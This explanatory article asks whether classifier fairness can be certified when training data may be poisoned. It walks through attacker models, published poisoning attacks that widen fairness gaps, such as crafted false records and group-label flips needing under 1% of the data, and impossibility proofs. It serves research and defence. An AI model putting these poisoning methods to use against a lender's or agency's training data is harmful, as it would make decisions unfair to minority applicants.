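# Can fairness of a trained model be certified when the training data may have been manipulated by an adversary?

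## What does it mean to certify fairness when the training data may be manipulated?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applications to grant or refuse, or job applicants to invite or not. Developers usually produce one by running a learner, a procedure that turns a dataset of past cases into a classifier, and then apply it to new cases. Because classifiers now influence decisions on credit, hiring and criminal justice, researchers have devised ways to measure whether a classifier treats groups of people alike, and ways to train classifiers that do well on those measures. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) point out in *FLEA* that these training methods all need accurate information about the population and about who belongs to which group.

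A lender may train a classifier on credit records that people outside the lender have tried to change. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, obtained an injunction against a Texas credit repair firm, alleging that it had filed false identity theft reports to explain away bad entries in its customers' credit histories, usually without their knowledge. The firm often failed, since credit bureaus can refuse reports they think are false. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported a similar FTC allegation against other credit repair sellers in August 2026. The credit bureau TransUnion calls the removal of accurate but negative entries "credit washing" and warns that it makes true credit risk harder for lenders to assess.

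Records of group membership can be false too. In *Bank of America, N.A.*, a notice of a November 2023 order, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reports that at least hundreds of the bank's loan officers skipped the legally required questions about race, ethnicity and sex between 2016 and late 2020, and recorded instead that applicants had declined to answer. The bank paid a $12 million penalty, and the CFPB ended the order in June 2025 after the bank had met its terms.

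Nobody in these cases seems to have been trying to make a lending model unfair. Deliberately altering training data to change the model learned from it is called data poisoning. Whether or not the false records are deliberate, the lender suspects that up to, say, 5% of its records are false but does not know which ones. Can anyone prove that the classifier it trains will still treat two groups nearly alike?

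### Measuring unfairness

The group membership in question is the protected attribute, for example sex or race. The population on which the lender will use the classifier, free of any manipulation, is the true distribution. Suppose that 1,000 applicants represent it exactly, that 200 of them belong to a minority, and that the classifier gives these results:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
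| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 100 |
| Would repay and get the loan | 450 | 80 |
| Would default | 300 | 100 |
| Would default and get the loan | 30 | 10 |

The minority share, P0, is 0.2. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of people who get the positive decision. Here 480 of 800 majority applicants (60%) and 90 of 200 minority applicants (45%) get a loan, so the gap is 15 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among only those people whose correct label is positive, here those who would repay. Their approval rates are 90% and 80%, so the gap is 10 percentage points.

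*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and a stricter condition, equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal approval rates both among applicants who would repay and among those who would default. The lender in the table approves 10% of defaulters in each group, but it fails equalized odds because its approval rates for those who would repay differ between groups.

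Hardt and his co-authors proposed these measures because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy it by approving the same percentage of each group, even if it chooses carefully in one and at random in the other. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect classifier. If the lender in the table could foresee every default, it would approve 62.5% of the majority and 50% of the minority, giving a demographic parity gap of 12.5 points and an equal opportunity gap of zero. Demographic parity is still widely used, and much of the theory of manipulated data covers both measures.

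### What a certificate asserts

A certificate is a proved bound on a model's unfairness that holds for every manipulation in a stated set. Written out, with h for the classifier learned from the altered data:

> For every attacker in the stated set, with probability at least 1 − δ, gap(h) ≤ ε.

The gap is defined on the true distribution, and ε is the guaranteed upper bound on it. The small probability that this guarantee fails is δ, which is needed because even unmanipulated training records are a random sample from the population.

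Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, argue for worst-case analysis because a learner that withstands a strong attacker also withstands every milder problem the attacker could have imitated. (PAC, "probably approximately correct", is the standard mathematical theory of learning from random samples.) Their guarantees fix the learner first, then let an attacker who knows the learner, the population and the clean data choose an attack. The guarantees must therefore hold even against an attack designed for that learner.

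Their guarantees also limit how far the gap exceeds that of the best classifier the learner could have picked, rather than the gap itself. A lender that wants a ceiling on the gap also needs to know how unfair that best classifier is.

Computing the gap on the data a lender already has is not enough, because manipulated records can hide the gap. Suppose the classifier from the table stays fixed and an attacker overwrites a random 50 of the 1,000 records with invented minority applicants whom the classifier approves. On average, this destroys 40 majority records and 10 minority ones. The dataset then holds 240 minority records, of which the classifier approves about 135, or 56.5%, while the majority rate stays at 60%. The measured gap falls to 3.5 points, but the true gap is still 15. Testing on a held-out part of the same dataset does not help, because that part also contains invented applicants.

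Good experimental results for a defence are better evidence, but only about the attacks tested. Konstantinov and Lampert mention a 2020 training method by Roh and colleagues that works against specific attacks on accuracy, but this doesn't show that it would work against attacks on fairness. Attacks on fairness do work in practice. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents one designed to make a classifier less fair while changing its overall accuracy as little as possible, so a developer who watches only accuracy could easily miss it.

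### Three things one can certify

The phrase "certified fair" can refer to a learning procedure, how one trained model depends on its dataset, or how a finished model behaves. Each meaning requires different proofs and data.

Konstantinov and Lampert study guarantees that a learning procedure, run on any population and against any attacker of a given strength, will return a classifier with at most a stated amount of excess unfairness. Such a guarantee holds before anyone collects data, which makes it the most general kind and the hardest to obtain. They also proved that on some problems no learner can rule out excess unfairness, however many records it gets.

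One way to certify a trained model is to prove that it is stable. The proof starts from a given dataset and covers every dataset that differs from it by no more than a permitted amount. If it shows that the prediction for one person would stay the same across all of those datasets, it is called a pointwise certificate. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that computes exactly whether flipped training labels could change a neural network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the method could certify up to 26.5% more flips at the median than an earlier approach that ignored the network's inner workings.

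A certificate against label flips can be useful even if an attacker has already changed the dataset. If the attacker flipped at most k labels, the honest dataset is at most k flips away from the one the lender has. A proof that a prediction stays the same for every dataset within k flips therefore shows that honest data would have led to the same prediction. It does not show that the predictions are fair, because honest data can produce an unfair classifier.

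**The finished model's behavior.** An auditor can also ignore how the classifier was trained and count its decisions on a trusted sample, meaning data known to come unaltered from the true distribution. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using trusted data this way as a precaution before a model is deployed. The certificate then covers every possible manipulation of the training data, because the audit measures the finished model directly. To measure the equal opportunity gap, the sample must have correct labels and include enough people from the smaller group. Among the 1,000 applicants in the table, only 100 are minority members who would repay, and one of the two rates being compared is calculated from them alone.

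### What the attacker may do

The first two kinds of certificate depend on an attacker model, a precise description of the permitted manipulations. The corruption rate α (alpha) is the fraction of training records the attacker may alter. Five models recur in the literature, here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Attacker model | Who picks the records | What the attacker may change in them |
|---|---|---|
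| Falsified group labels | The attacker | The protected attribute |
| Flipped labels | The attacker | The correct label |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Everything |
| Nasty noise | The attacker | Everything |
| Whole sources taken over | The attacker, by entire datasets | Everything |

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, study falsified group labels. Their attacker sees all the data, chooses any α fraction of the records and changes the protected attribute in them arbitrarily. The model is motivated by strategic misreporting and by software that makes correlated mistakes when it guesses missing race or ethnicity data. The attacker who flips outcome labels can also choose which records to change, but edits the outcome instead, for example by making a borrower who defaulted appear to have repaid. Neither attacker can add records of invented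 people.

In Konstantinov and Lampert's model of malicious noise, a clean dataset is first drawn from the true distribution. Each record is then marked independently with probability α, which must be below one half. The attacker, who knows everything and has unlimited computing power, can replace the marked records with anything but leaves the rest unchanged. The learner receives the resulting dataset without the marks.

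Under nasty noise, the attacker chooses which records to corrupt, instead of a coin toss deciding. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) explains that an attacker under malicious noise can add bad records but cannot choose which good ones to remove. The difference matters most for small groups. If the 1,000 applicants in the table are the training data and α is 5%, malicious noise removes about 5 of the 100 minority applicants who would repay. Under nasty noise, the attacker can delete 50 of them at the same α, and all 100 if α is 10%.

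For accuracy alone, researchers know fairly well how much this extra freedom helps the attacker. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites older results showing that, for nearly any learning problem, the lowest error a deterministic classifier can guarantee is α/(1 − α) under malicious noise and 2α under nasty noise. At α = 5%, these are 5.3% and 10%. The paper's own theorems concern learners that must run in reasonable time. If the learner has to work for every possible population, tolerance of malicious noise at a given rate implies tolerance of nasty noise at the same rate, with a somewhat larger error. If the population is fixed in advance, the two tolerable rates can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, given a standard assumption from cryptography. Konstantinov and Lampert left open whether nasty noise also worsens the limits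 on fairness. Their impossibility results still apply under nasty noise, since a nasty attacker can do everything a malicious one can.

The table ranks the attackers only roughly by strength. Celis and her co-authors describe malicious noise as weaker than the model they study, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert list attacks on the protected attribute among the weaker ones. Each is partly right, because an attacker who falsifies the protected attribute can choose whose records to change but can edit only that field, while a malicious-noise attacker can edit every field but only in randomly selected records. Neither can therefore do everything the other can. Nasty noise includes both attackers, as well as label flipping. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022) obtains the label-flipping attacker by restricting the nasty-noise attacker to changing labels.

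An attacker who takes over whole data sources can corrupt the most records. Iofinova and her co-authors consider a learner that receives several datasets, say from the branches of a hospital chain. The attacker may completely rewrite some datasets and leave the rest untouched, and the learner does not know which are which. An attacker who controls four of ten equally large sources controls 40% of all records. But the false records are confined to those sources, so the learner can compare one source with another. With enough data, the researchers' method protects the learner as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources. If the attacker controls half or more, the problem has no solution in general.

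None of these models requires the corruption to be deliberate. Typing errors, skewed sampling and careless labeling all fall within the stated sets if they affect few enough records. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, make this explicit by restating malicious noise as a shift in the population. The learner draws its records from a distribution that differs from the true one by at most α in total variation, so no event's probability changes by more than α. The 5% in a certificate is therefore an assumed limit on everything wrong with the data, deliberate or not, and the certificate is void if the assumption is false.

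### The constant classifier

A classifier that approves everyone passes every fairness test in this section, whatever the attacker does, and so does one that refuses everyone. If everyone is approved, the approval rate is 100% in both groups, among those who would repay and among those who would default, so both gaps are zero and equalized odds holds. Hardt and his co-authors note that this solution is trivial. Konstantinov and Lampert add that a learner that ignores the data and returns a constant classifier is perfectly fair on any population and against any attacker. Their impossibility proofs therefore use hypothesis classes (the sets of classifiers from which a learner may choose) that contain no constant classifier.

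Such fairness would make the lender's decisions less accurate. The classifier in the table misjudges 110 of 1,000 applicants, turning down 70 who would repay and accepting 40 who would default. Approving everyone would misjudge 400, and refusing everyone would misjudge 600. A certificate that bounds the gap but not the error rate is therefore almost meaningless.

Konstantinov and Lampert consider error and the fairness gap together in two ways. The first is a combined score, the error rate plus λ times the gap, where λ expresses how much accuracy the lender would give up for a smaller gap. Lower scores are better. With λ = 1 and the demographic parity gap, the classifier in the table scores 0.11 + 0.15 = 0.26 and approving everyone scores 0.40, so the classifier in the table is better. With λ = 2, the scores are 0.41 and 0.40, so approving everyone is better by the lender's own standard.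 A guarantee on the combined score can therefore favor the constant classifier if λ is large enough.

The other way is to bound the error and the gap separately, each against a single classifier that is the best available on both. Such a classifier plausibly exists for equal opportunity, since perfect prediction has no error and no gap, but it may not exist for demographic parity. In the table, perfect prediction has a gap of 12.5 points and approving everyone has none. If the hypothesis class contains both, a classifier that is best on both measures would need zero error and zero gap, which is impossible because the two groups repay at different rates.

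## How much unfairness have data-poisoning attacks produced in experiments?

In published experiments, attackers who supplied about 9% of the training records widened the gap between two groups by 0 to 48 percentage points. The increase depended on the dataset, the attack and whether the developer had trained the model to be fair.

### The first attacks on fairness

Most early research on data poisoning studied attacks that make a classifier less accurate. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) adapted one of these attacks to make a classifier less fair. The attacker adds false records to the training data and adjusts each one in small steps, always in the direction that most worsens a score computed on clean data. The score worsens as the classifier refuses more members of a disadvantaged group and approves more members of an advantaged one. Each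 false record must stay within the range of values found in real records.

The researchers attacked logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability, and a similar linear model. On ten artificial datasets of 2,000 records each, the attack widened the demographic parity gap every time and moderately reduced accuracy. It had the largest effect on datasets where the two groups already differed most.

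The experiments also used COMPAS, a dataset on 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, in which the task is to predict who was rearrested within two years of release. The fairness gap grew with the number of false records. An attacker who knew neither the model nor its training data also succeeded by planning the attack on a substitute model. But once false records exceeded about 20%, this attacker's results became erratic, and accuracy fell so sharply that a developer could easily have noticed.

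Solans and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack on accuracy for comparison, and it affected fairness far less than their fairness attack did. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020), Mehrabi and colleagues also found that a strong attack on accuracy had little effect on fairness. Their own fairness attacks mostly did more harm than the one by Solans and colleagues.

### Why a fairness constraint can help the attacker

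A developer can train with a fairness constraint, which makes the learner pick the most accurate classifier whose gap on the training data stays below a set limit. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested such learners under attack in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. They measured the equalized odds gap. To get it, they computed the difference in error rate between groups separately for people with positive labels and people with negative labels, then took the larger of the two.

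Their attacker adds one record for every ten honest ones, which makes α about 9%. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker cannot invent anything, and can only choose real people, with their real labels, from a separate pool. These are the results for logistic regression on COMPAS, averaged over 100 runs:

| Limit on the gap in training | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data | Gap, clean data | Gap, poisoned data |
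|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 93.7% | 87.6% | 21 points | 26 points |
| 10 points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 6 points | 37 points |
| Zero | 87.4% | 71.6% | 7 points | 53 points |

The fairness constraints worked on clean data. On poisoned data, models with stricter limits had larger fairness gaps on new cases, and every constrained model was less fair than the unconstrained one, even though the constrained models met their limits on the poisoned training data. When the attacker could also flip labels, the gap reached 55 points for the model with a limit of zero.

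The attacker in the table aimed only at accuracy when there was no limit, and at both accuracy and fairness otherwise. This change in aim does not explain the whole difference. When the zero-limit learner was given the poison designed for the unconstrained model, its accuracy fell to 70.8% and its gap rose to 27 points.

The placement of the attacker's records explains this result. Equalized odds divides people into four cells, by group and by correct label, and the constraint gives each cell's error rate equal weight regardless of the cell's size. In this dataset the smallest cell holds 7.2% of the 2,111 honest training records, or about 152 people. The attacker adds 211 records, 9% of the resulting dataset, and places most of them in that cell. If all 211 went there, they would make up 58% of the cell.

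An unconstrained learner can misclassify the poisoned records and add little to its overall loss, and Chang and colleagues found that its accuracy on them was close to zero. A fairness-constrained learner cannot do this, because a high error rate in one cell counts as unfairness. It can close the apparent gap by classifying more of the poisoned cell correctly or by making more mistakes in the other group. The constrained models did both, and lost most of their accuracy on the larger group.

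These effect sizes are not reliable estimates for real lenders. Before the experiment, the researchers removed the 40% of records that were hardest to classify and put them in the attacker's pool. This made the honest data unusually easy to classify and the poison unusually hard. On the unfiltered COMPAS data, logistic regression is right only 66.6% of the time, compared with 53% for a constant classifier.

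Results were milder on Adult, a set of 48,842 census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Choosing real records raised the zero-limit learner's gap from 3 to 19 points but barely changed the unconstrained learner's gap. With label flipping, the strongest attack raised the zero-limit learner's gap to 34 points and cut its accuracy from 92.7% to 84.6%, compared with 81% for a constant classifier.

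In one comparison run on Adult, adding randomly chosen records with the wrong label raised the gap of the zero-limit learner from 3 to 24 points. The reported group shares suggest that this happened because only about 400 of the 15,385 clean training records are women with high incomes. Random selection picks about 420 women with low incomes, and flipping their labels puts them all in that group, where they outnumber the real members. This result is at least as worrying as the attacks, since careless labeling could have the same effect.

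### Does a stricter constraint always make things worse?

Van, Du and colleagues (2021) ran similar experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* with support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Their attacker can choose how much to target accuracy and how much to target fairness, and in one version can also change a yes-or-no feature of each added record. The experiments used the same kind of filtered COMPAS data and the same α of about 9%.

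When the learner had to keep its equalized odds gap below 5 points, the feature-changing attack aimed at fairness raised the gap on new cases from 8 to 21 points. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 89.7%. With demographic parity as the constraint, the pattern was different:

| Limit on the demographic parity gap in training | Gap, clean data | Gap, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 17.5 points | 24.6 points |
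| 10 points | 16.9 points | 21.9 points |
| 7 points | 10.7 points | 18.3 points |
| 5 points | 9.5 points | 15.9 points |

Here the attack added between 5 and 8 points to the gap whatever the limit, so strictness seems to have made little difference to the learner's vulnerability. Van and colleagues conclude that a stricter limit made the learner less vulnerable, because it left a smaller gap after the attack. A learner that enforced exact demographic parity became slightly fairer under attack, with its gap falling from 4.6 to 3.1 points.

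The contrast with equalized odds may be due to the size of the attacker's target. Demographic parity compares whole groups, and the smaller group makes up about 40% of the filtered COMPAS data. The 211 extra records can outweigh a cell of 152 records but not a group that large.

Van and colleagues also varied the amount of poison. They used attacks aimed mostly at accuracy, on a learner with a 7-point limit on the equalized-odds gap. At an α of 2.4%, an attack that chose real records as poison cut accuracy from 94.9% to 88.2% and left the gap at 8.6 points. At an α of 13%, accuracy was 79.9% and the gap was 13.4 points.

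The master's thesis *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that, on five real datasets, neither of two attacks had a statistically significant effect on unconstrained logistic regression. It concludes that enforcing fairness creates the vulnerability. That conclusion is too general. A fairness constraint can make a model more vulnerable, but Solans and colleagues also widened the fairness gap of unconstrained logistic regression.

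### How few false records are enough?

These attackers did as much damage as they could with a fixed number of records. In *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022) instead asked how much data an attacker must change to make a fair learner return a particular classifier. Their attacker may flip class labels and group labels but cannot change any other features. Their learner knows the whole population, as altered by the attacker, and returns the most accurate classifier whose equal opportunity gap is exactly zero.

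A target classifier must look perfectly fair on the altered data, or the learner will reject it. Among people whose correct label is positive, let p and q be the refused and approved members of one group, and r and s the refused and approved members of the other, all as shares of the whole population. Jo and colleagues proved that making the target look fair requires changing at least this share of the data:

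> |ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s)

For the lender with 1,000 applicants, suppose the classifier is the most accurate one available and does not use group membership. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 80 of 100 in the minority and 450 of 500 in the majority, so p = 0.02, q = 0.08, r = 0.05 and s = 0.45. The formula gives 0.005 / 0.53, or 0.94% of the data.

The attacker uses this to change the recorded group of minority applicants who would repay but whom the classifier refuses. Recording nine or ten of these 20 people as majority members brings both approval rates to about 88%, which removes the true 10-point gap from the data. The attacker changes no outcome labels, so the classifier is still the most accurate one, and a learner that requires perfect fairness will now accept it.

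When the target is already the most accurate classifier, the formula gives the exact share the attacker needs. That share is proportional to the gap and to the fraction of the population that belongs to the smaller group and has a positive label, so small groups are easy to attack.

For any other target, the attacker first flips outcome labels until the target is the most accurate classifier, then flips group labels until it looks fair. The total number of flips is an upper bound on how many the attacker needs, and it can be far too high. For example, if the target is the fair classifier that the learner would have chosen anyway, the attacker doesn't need to flip any labels.

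Jo and colleagues then tried group flipping on 6,000 artificial records, with ordinary logistic regression as the target. They attacked three fair learners: a standard one with a fairness constraint, Celis and colleagues' method for falsified group labels, and FR-Train, a 2020 method by Roh and colleagues that also uses a clean validation set. Their gap is the largest difference, among people with positive labels, between either group's approval rate and the overall rate.

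| Learner | Clean data | Records chosen as in Chang and colleagues | 3.2% of records altered by group flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constraint | 79% accurate, gap 5 points | 78%, 2 points | 85%, 14 points |
| Celis and co-authors' method | 81%, 6 points | 78%, 3 points | 88%, 19 points |
| FR-Train | 79%, 3 points | 77%, 2 points | 82%, 8 points |

All three learners became more accurate as they became less fair, because the attack pushed them back toward the unconstrained model, which is 88% accurate and has a gap of 19 points. Konstantinov and Lampert had shown in theory that an attacker can harm fairness without reducing accuracy.

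The method from Celis et al. did worst, even though it was designed to resist this kind of attacker. It loosens its fairness limit to allow for the expected amount of corruption, and the unfair classifier satisfied the looser limit. Flipping group labels at random raised its gap to 18 points, almost as high as the planned attack did.

### Attacks since 2025

*Adversarial Bias*, by Chan and Tong, returns to models with no fairness constraint, on the grounds that many models in use have none. It starts with a theorem about naive Bayes, a simple classifier. Naive Bayes scores each possible label by multiplying frequencies from the training data: how common the label is and, among people with that label, how common the person's group and each of their other features are.

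The attacker adds records in which everyone in the advantaged group has a positive label and everyone in the disadvantaged group has a negative one. These records contain equal numbers of each label, and their other features are random. With enough of these records, the label frequencies and other features no longer favor either decision, so the classifier decides every case by group membership. It approves everyone in the advantaged group and rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group, making the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps both 100 percentage points.

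This proof assumes the attacker can add unlimited false records. It shows that naive Bayes has no inherent limit on unfairness, but not how much unfairness an attacker who controls 5% of the data could cause.

For their experiments, Chan and Tong replaced the random features with those of real people for whom a substitute model's predictions did not yet depend on group alone. Unlike the attack by Solans and colleagues, their attack does not require a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, so it also works on decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. They tested it on four types of model and three datasets (German credit records, drug use and COMPAS), with gender as the protected attribute. They compared it with anchoring attacks, which Mehrabi and colleagues had introduced and which plant mislabeled records near real ones.

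Their main comparison gives each attacker as many false records as there are honest ones, so α is 50%. These are three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, with the most harmful anchoring attack in each:

| Model and data | New attack: change in gap | New attack: change in accuracy | Anchoring: change in gap | Anchoring: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, German credit | +83 points | −24 points | +37 points | −7 points |
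| Decision tree, COMPAS | +78 points | −31 points | −4 points | −2 points |
| Nearest neighbors, COMPAS | +16 points | −4 points | +5 points | −6 points |

The gap here is again the one for equalized odds. In four of the twelve combinations, the new attack raised it to 100 points, which no anchoring attack did. But it also lowered accuracy by at least 18 points in eleven of the twelve, so at this dose an attack meant to be stealthy would be hard for a developer to miss. An α of 50% is also more than malicious noise allows. Chan and Tong left testing on models trained for fairness to later work.

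Similar attacks exist for collaborative training, in which several organizations train one model without pooling their data. *Fairis* (2026) cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues that increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%. FairFed, an existing method for keeping collaboratively trained models fair, did not contain the attack.

### What attacks can and cannot prove

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the possible harm. Chang and colleagues' 55-point gap shows that the worst case for that learner and dataset, at an α of 9%, is at least about that bad, so any certificate guaranteeing a much smaller gap under those conditions would be false. The true worst case may be worse, since a better attack might exist.

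A failed attack does not set an upper bound on the unfairness that other attacks could cause. All three learners that Jo and colleagues tested had smaller gaps after Chang and colleagues' attack than on clean data, so a developer who ran only that attack could have concluded that they were robust. But flipping a few group labels more than doubled each learner's gap. Decision trees also looked safe at first. Solans and colleagues had only limited success against them, and the anchoring attack slightly reduced the gap of the COMPAS tree. The 2025 attack then widened that tree's gap by 78 points.

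Of the results here, only the lower bound by Jo and colleagues covers attacks nobody has tried. In the lender's case, no attacker who flips labels or groups in less than 0.94% of the data can make that classifier look perfectly fair. But the bound applies only to that classifier, and an attacker may be able to force a different unfair one by changing less of the data.

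## Why can no learning method rule out extra unfairness?

Konstantinov and Lampert proved that for some hypothesis classes, a lender cannot rule out extra unfairness from an attack by switching to another learner or collecting more data. Whichever learner it uses with such a class, there is a population and an attacker for which the learner will, at least half the time, return a less fair classifier than another it could have picked.

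### The theorem

The result for demographic parity assumes malicious noise, meaning the attacker can overwrite only randomly selected records. It holds for any corruption rate α below one half and any minority share P0 up to one half. The majority's share is P1 = 1 − P0.

There is a finite hypothesis class such that, for every learner that picks a classifier from it, some population with minority share P0, some attacker with corruption rate α, and some classifier h* in the class produce the following result. With probability at least 1/2, the learner's classifier has both an error rate at least min(α/(1 − α), 2·P0·P1) higher than that of h* and a demographic parity gap at least min(α/(2·P0·P1·(1 − α)), 1) larger than that of h*.

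The theorem also needs at least four distinct inputs, where an input is everything the classifier can see about a person.

### Two towns with the same data

The proof describes two populations in which different classifiers are best, then shows how an attacker can make their training data look the same. Suppose a lender decides on each loan knowing only which of four branches the applicant visited. It is about to open in a town where 20% of people belong to a minority, and α is 5%. The town is either Town A or Town B, and 1,900 applicants represent each exactly. The hypothesis class contains just two classifiers:

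| Branch | Applicants in Town A | Applicants in Town B | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 majority, all would repay | The same | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | 330 minority, all would default | The same | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | 50 minority, all would repay | 50 majority, all would default | Approve | Refuse |
| 4 | 50 majority, all would default | 50 minority, all would repay | Refuse | Approve |

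The towns differ only at branches 3 and 4, which few people visit, and the classifiers disagree only there.

In Town A, classifier A makes no mistakes. It approves 1,470 of 1,520 majority applicants (96.7%) and 50 of 380 minority applicants (13.2%), so its demographic parity gap is 83.6 percentage points. Classifier B misjudges the 100 people at branches 3 and 4, which is 5.3% of the town. It approves every majority applicant and no minority applicant, so its gap is 100 percentage points. In Town B, the two classifiers' error rates and gaps are swapped.

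The lender now collects 2,000 past records, and chance hands about 100 of them to the attacker. The other 1,900 are honest and, on average, match the table. In Town A, the attacker tosses a coin for each record it controls. On heads it writes in a majority applicant who visited branch 3 and defaulted, and on tails a minority applicant who visited branch 4 and repaid. These are the people who would be found at those branches in Town B. In Town B, the attacker writes in the people from Town A instead. In either town, the lender receives on average:

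| Branch | Records in the lender's dataset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 majority applicants who repaid |
| 2 | 330 minority applicants who defaulted |
| 3 | 50 minority applicants who repaid, 50 majority applicants who defaulted |
| 4 | 50 minority applicants who repaid, 50 majority applicants who defaulted |

Any particular dataset is exactly as likely to come from Town A as from Town B. The lender may notice that branches 3 and 4 each contain two very different kinds of people, and may even work out what the attacker did, but it still cannot tell which half of those records is false.

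For any learner, let q be the probability that it returns classifier A when it receives data of this kind. The data have the same distribution in both towns, so q is the same in both. The learner picks the wrong classifier with probability 1 − q in Town A and q in Town B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. With two million records instead of 2,000, the lender would know the proportions in the second table more precisely, but they would still be the same for both towns.

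Konstantinov and Lampert took this technique from Kearns and Li, who called it the method of induced distributions in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. The induced distribution is the mixture of the true population and the attacker's records. Kearns and Li used the method to show that no learner can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α). By their summary, a learner can tolerate at most about 10% false records if it must be 90% accurate.

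### How large the extra unfairness is

Calculated from the theorem's formulas, the limits at α = 5% are:

| Minority share P0 | Excess error, at least | Excess gap, at least | Gap of the better classifier in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 points | 11 points | 89 points |
| 20% | 5.3 points | 16 points | 84 points |
| 5% | 5.3 points | 55 points | 45 points |
| 2% | 3.9 points | 100 points | 0 points |

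The worse classifier has a gap of 100 points in every row.

When the minority share is 2%, the attacker controls more records than it needs, so it leaves about a quarter of them unchanged, which lowers the effective corruption rate to 3.8%. Kearns and Li used the same trick earlier. Classifier A now approves 98% of each group in Town A and makes no mistakes, while classifier B approves the whole majority and refuses the whole minority. The lender cannot tell from its data which classifier is which. At this α, the excess gap reaches 100 points for any minority share below about 2.7%.

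In the 20% row, even the better classifier has a gap of 84 points, and the theorem concerns only the excess over that gap. A skeptic could object that this case shows an attacker making a very unfair classifier slightly more unfair, rather than making a fair one unfair.

The result does not depend on the high starting gap, as a modified example shows. Branch 1 now serves 760 majority and 140 minority applicants, who would all repay, and branch 2 serves 710 majority and 190 minority applicants, who would all default. Branches 3 and 4 are unchanged. In Town A, classifier A now approves exactly half of each group and makes no mistakes. Classifier B approves 53.3% of the majority and 36.8% of the minority, so its gap is 16 points. The same attack makes the towns indistinguishable. An attacker who controls 5% of the records can therefore hide the difference between a classifier with no gap and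 one with a gap of 16 points, even though the minority is a fifth of the population.

### Equal opportunity

Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for the equal opportunity gap, which counts only people whose correct label is positive. Here the important quantity is P10, the share of the whole population that belongs to the minority and has a positive label. P11 is the same share for the majority. Konstantinov and Lampert assume that P10 is no larger than P11 and that some people have negative labels. With five distinct inputs instead of four, they prove that for some hypothesis class any learner can be forced, again with probability at least 1/2, to accept both

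> - an excess error of at least min(α/(1 − α), 2·P10, 2·(1 − P10 − P11)), and
> - an excess equal opportunity gap of at least min(α/(2·P10·(1 − α)), 1, (1 − P10 − P11)/P10).

The terms containing 1 − P10 − P11 matter only if very few people have negative labels.

Of the 1,000 loan applicants introduced at the start, 100 were minority members who would repay and 500 were majority members who would repay, so P10 is 0.1 and P11 is 0.5. At α = 5%, the theorem gives an excess error of 5.3 percentage points and an excess gap of 26 percentage points.

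The proof again uses two towns. In a town of 1,900 people with these shares, 950 majority members and 190 minority members would repay. Among these minority members, 140 visit a branch where both classifiers approve everyone, and 50 visit a rare branch where the classifiers disagree. The better classifier makes no mistakes and has no gap. The worse one refuses those 50, or 26% of the minority members who would repay, but refuses no majority members who would repay. The attacker hides which classifier is better in the same way as before.

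The better classifier is perfectly accurate and fair, so all of the excess is real unfairness. The limit is also harsher than the one for demographic parity when few minority members have positive labels. Suppose the minority is 5% of the population and half of its members would repay, so that P10 is 2.5%. An attacker with 5% of the records can hide the difference between a perfect classifier and one that refuses every minority member who would repay. The guaranteed damage for demographic parity was 55 points at the same minority share.

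### What the proof depends on

Both theorems show that a hard hypothesis class exists, but not that the classes lenders use are hard. In ordinary learning from clean data, picking the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data works for every finite hypothesis class if there is enough data. Konstantinov and Lampert showed that no method works for every finite class when the classifier must also be fair and an attacker can manipulate the data. A good learner might still exist for a particular class. The limit on accuracy is much broader, because it applies whatever hypothesis class the learner uses. Kearns and Li needed only two possible target classifiers that agree on some inputs, where each accepts some inputs that the other rejects.

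The result also depends heavily on requiring the learner to pick from the hard class. Suppose the lender could use a third classifier that approves everyone at branches 1, 3 and 4. In either town, it would misjudge 50 people (2.6%), approve the whole majority and approve 13.2% of the minority. Its gap would be 86.8 points, only 3.3 points more than that of the better classifier. The lender could adopt it without looking at any data, which would reduce the guaranteed excess gap from 16 points to 3. Blum and colleagues relax the restriction systematically by letting the learner randomize its decisions.

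The two classifiers also do not take group membership as an input. At branches 3 and 4, minority applicants repay and majority applicants default in both towns, and the attacker's false records follow the same pattern. A classifier that used group membership could therefore classify everyone in both towns correctly, and this attack would fail. A different construction might still defeat such classifiers.

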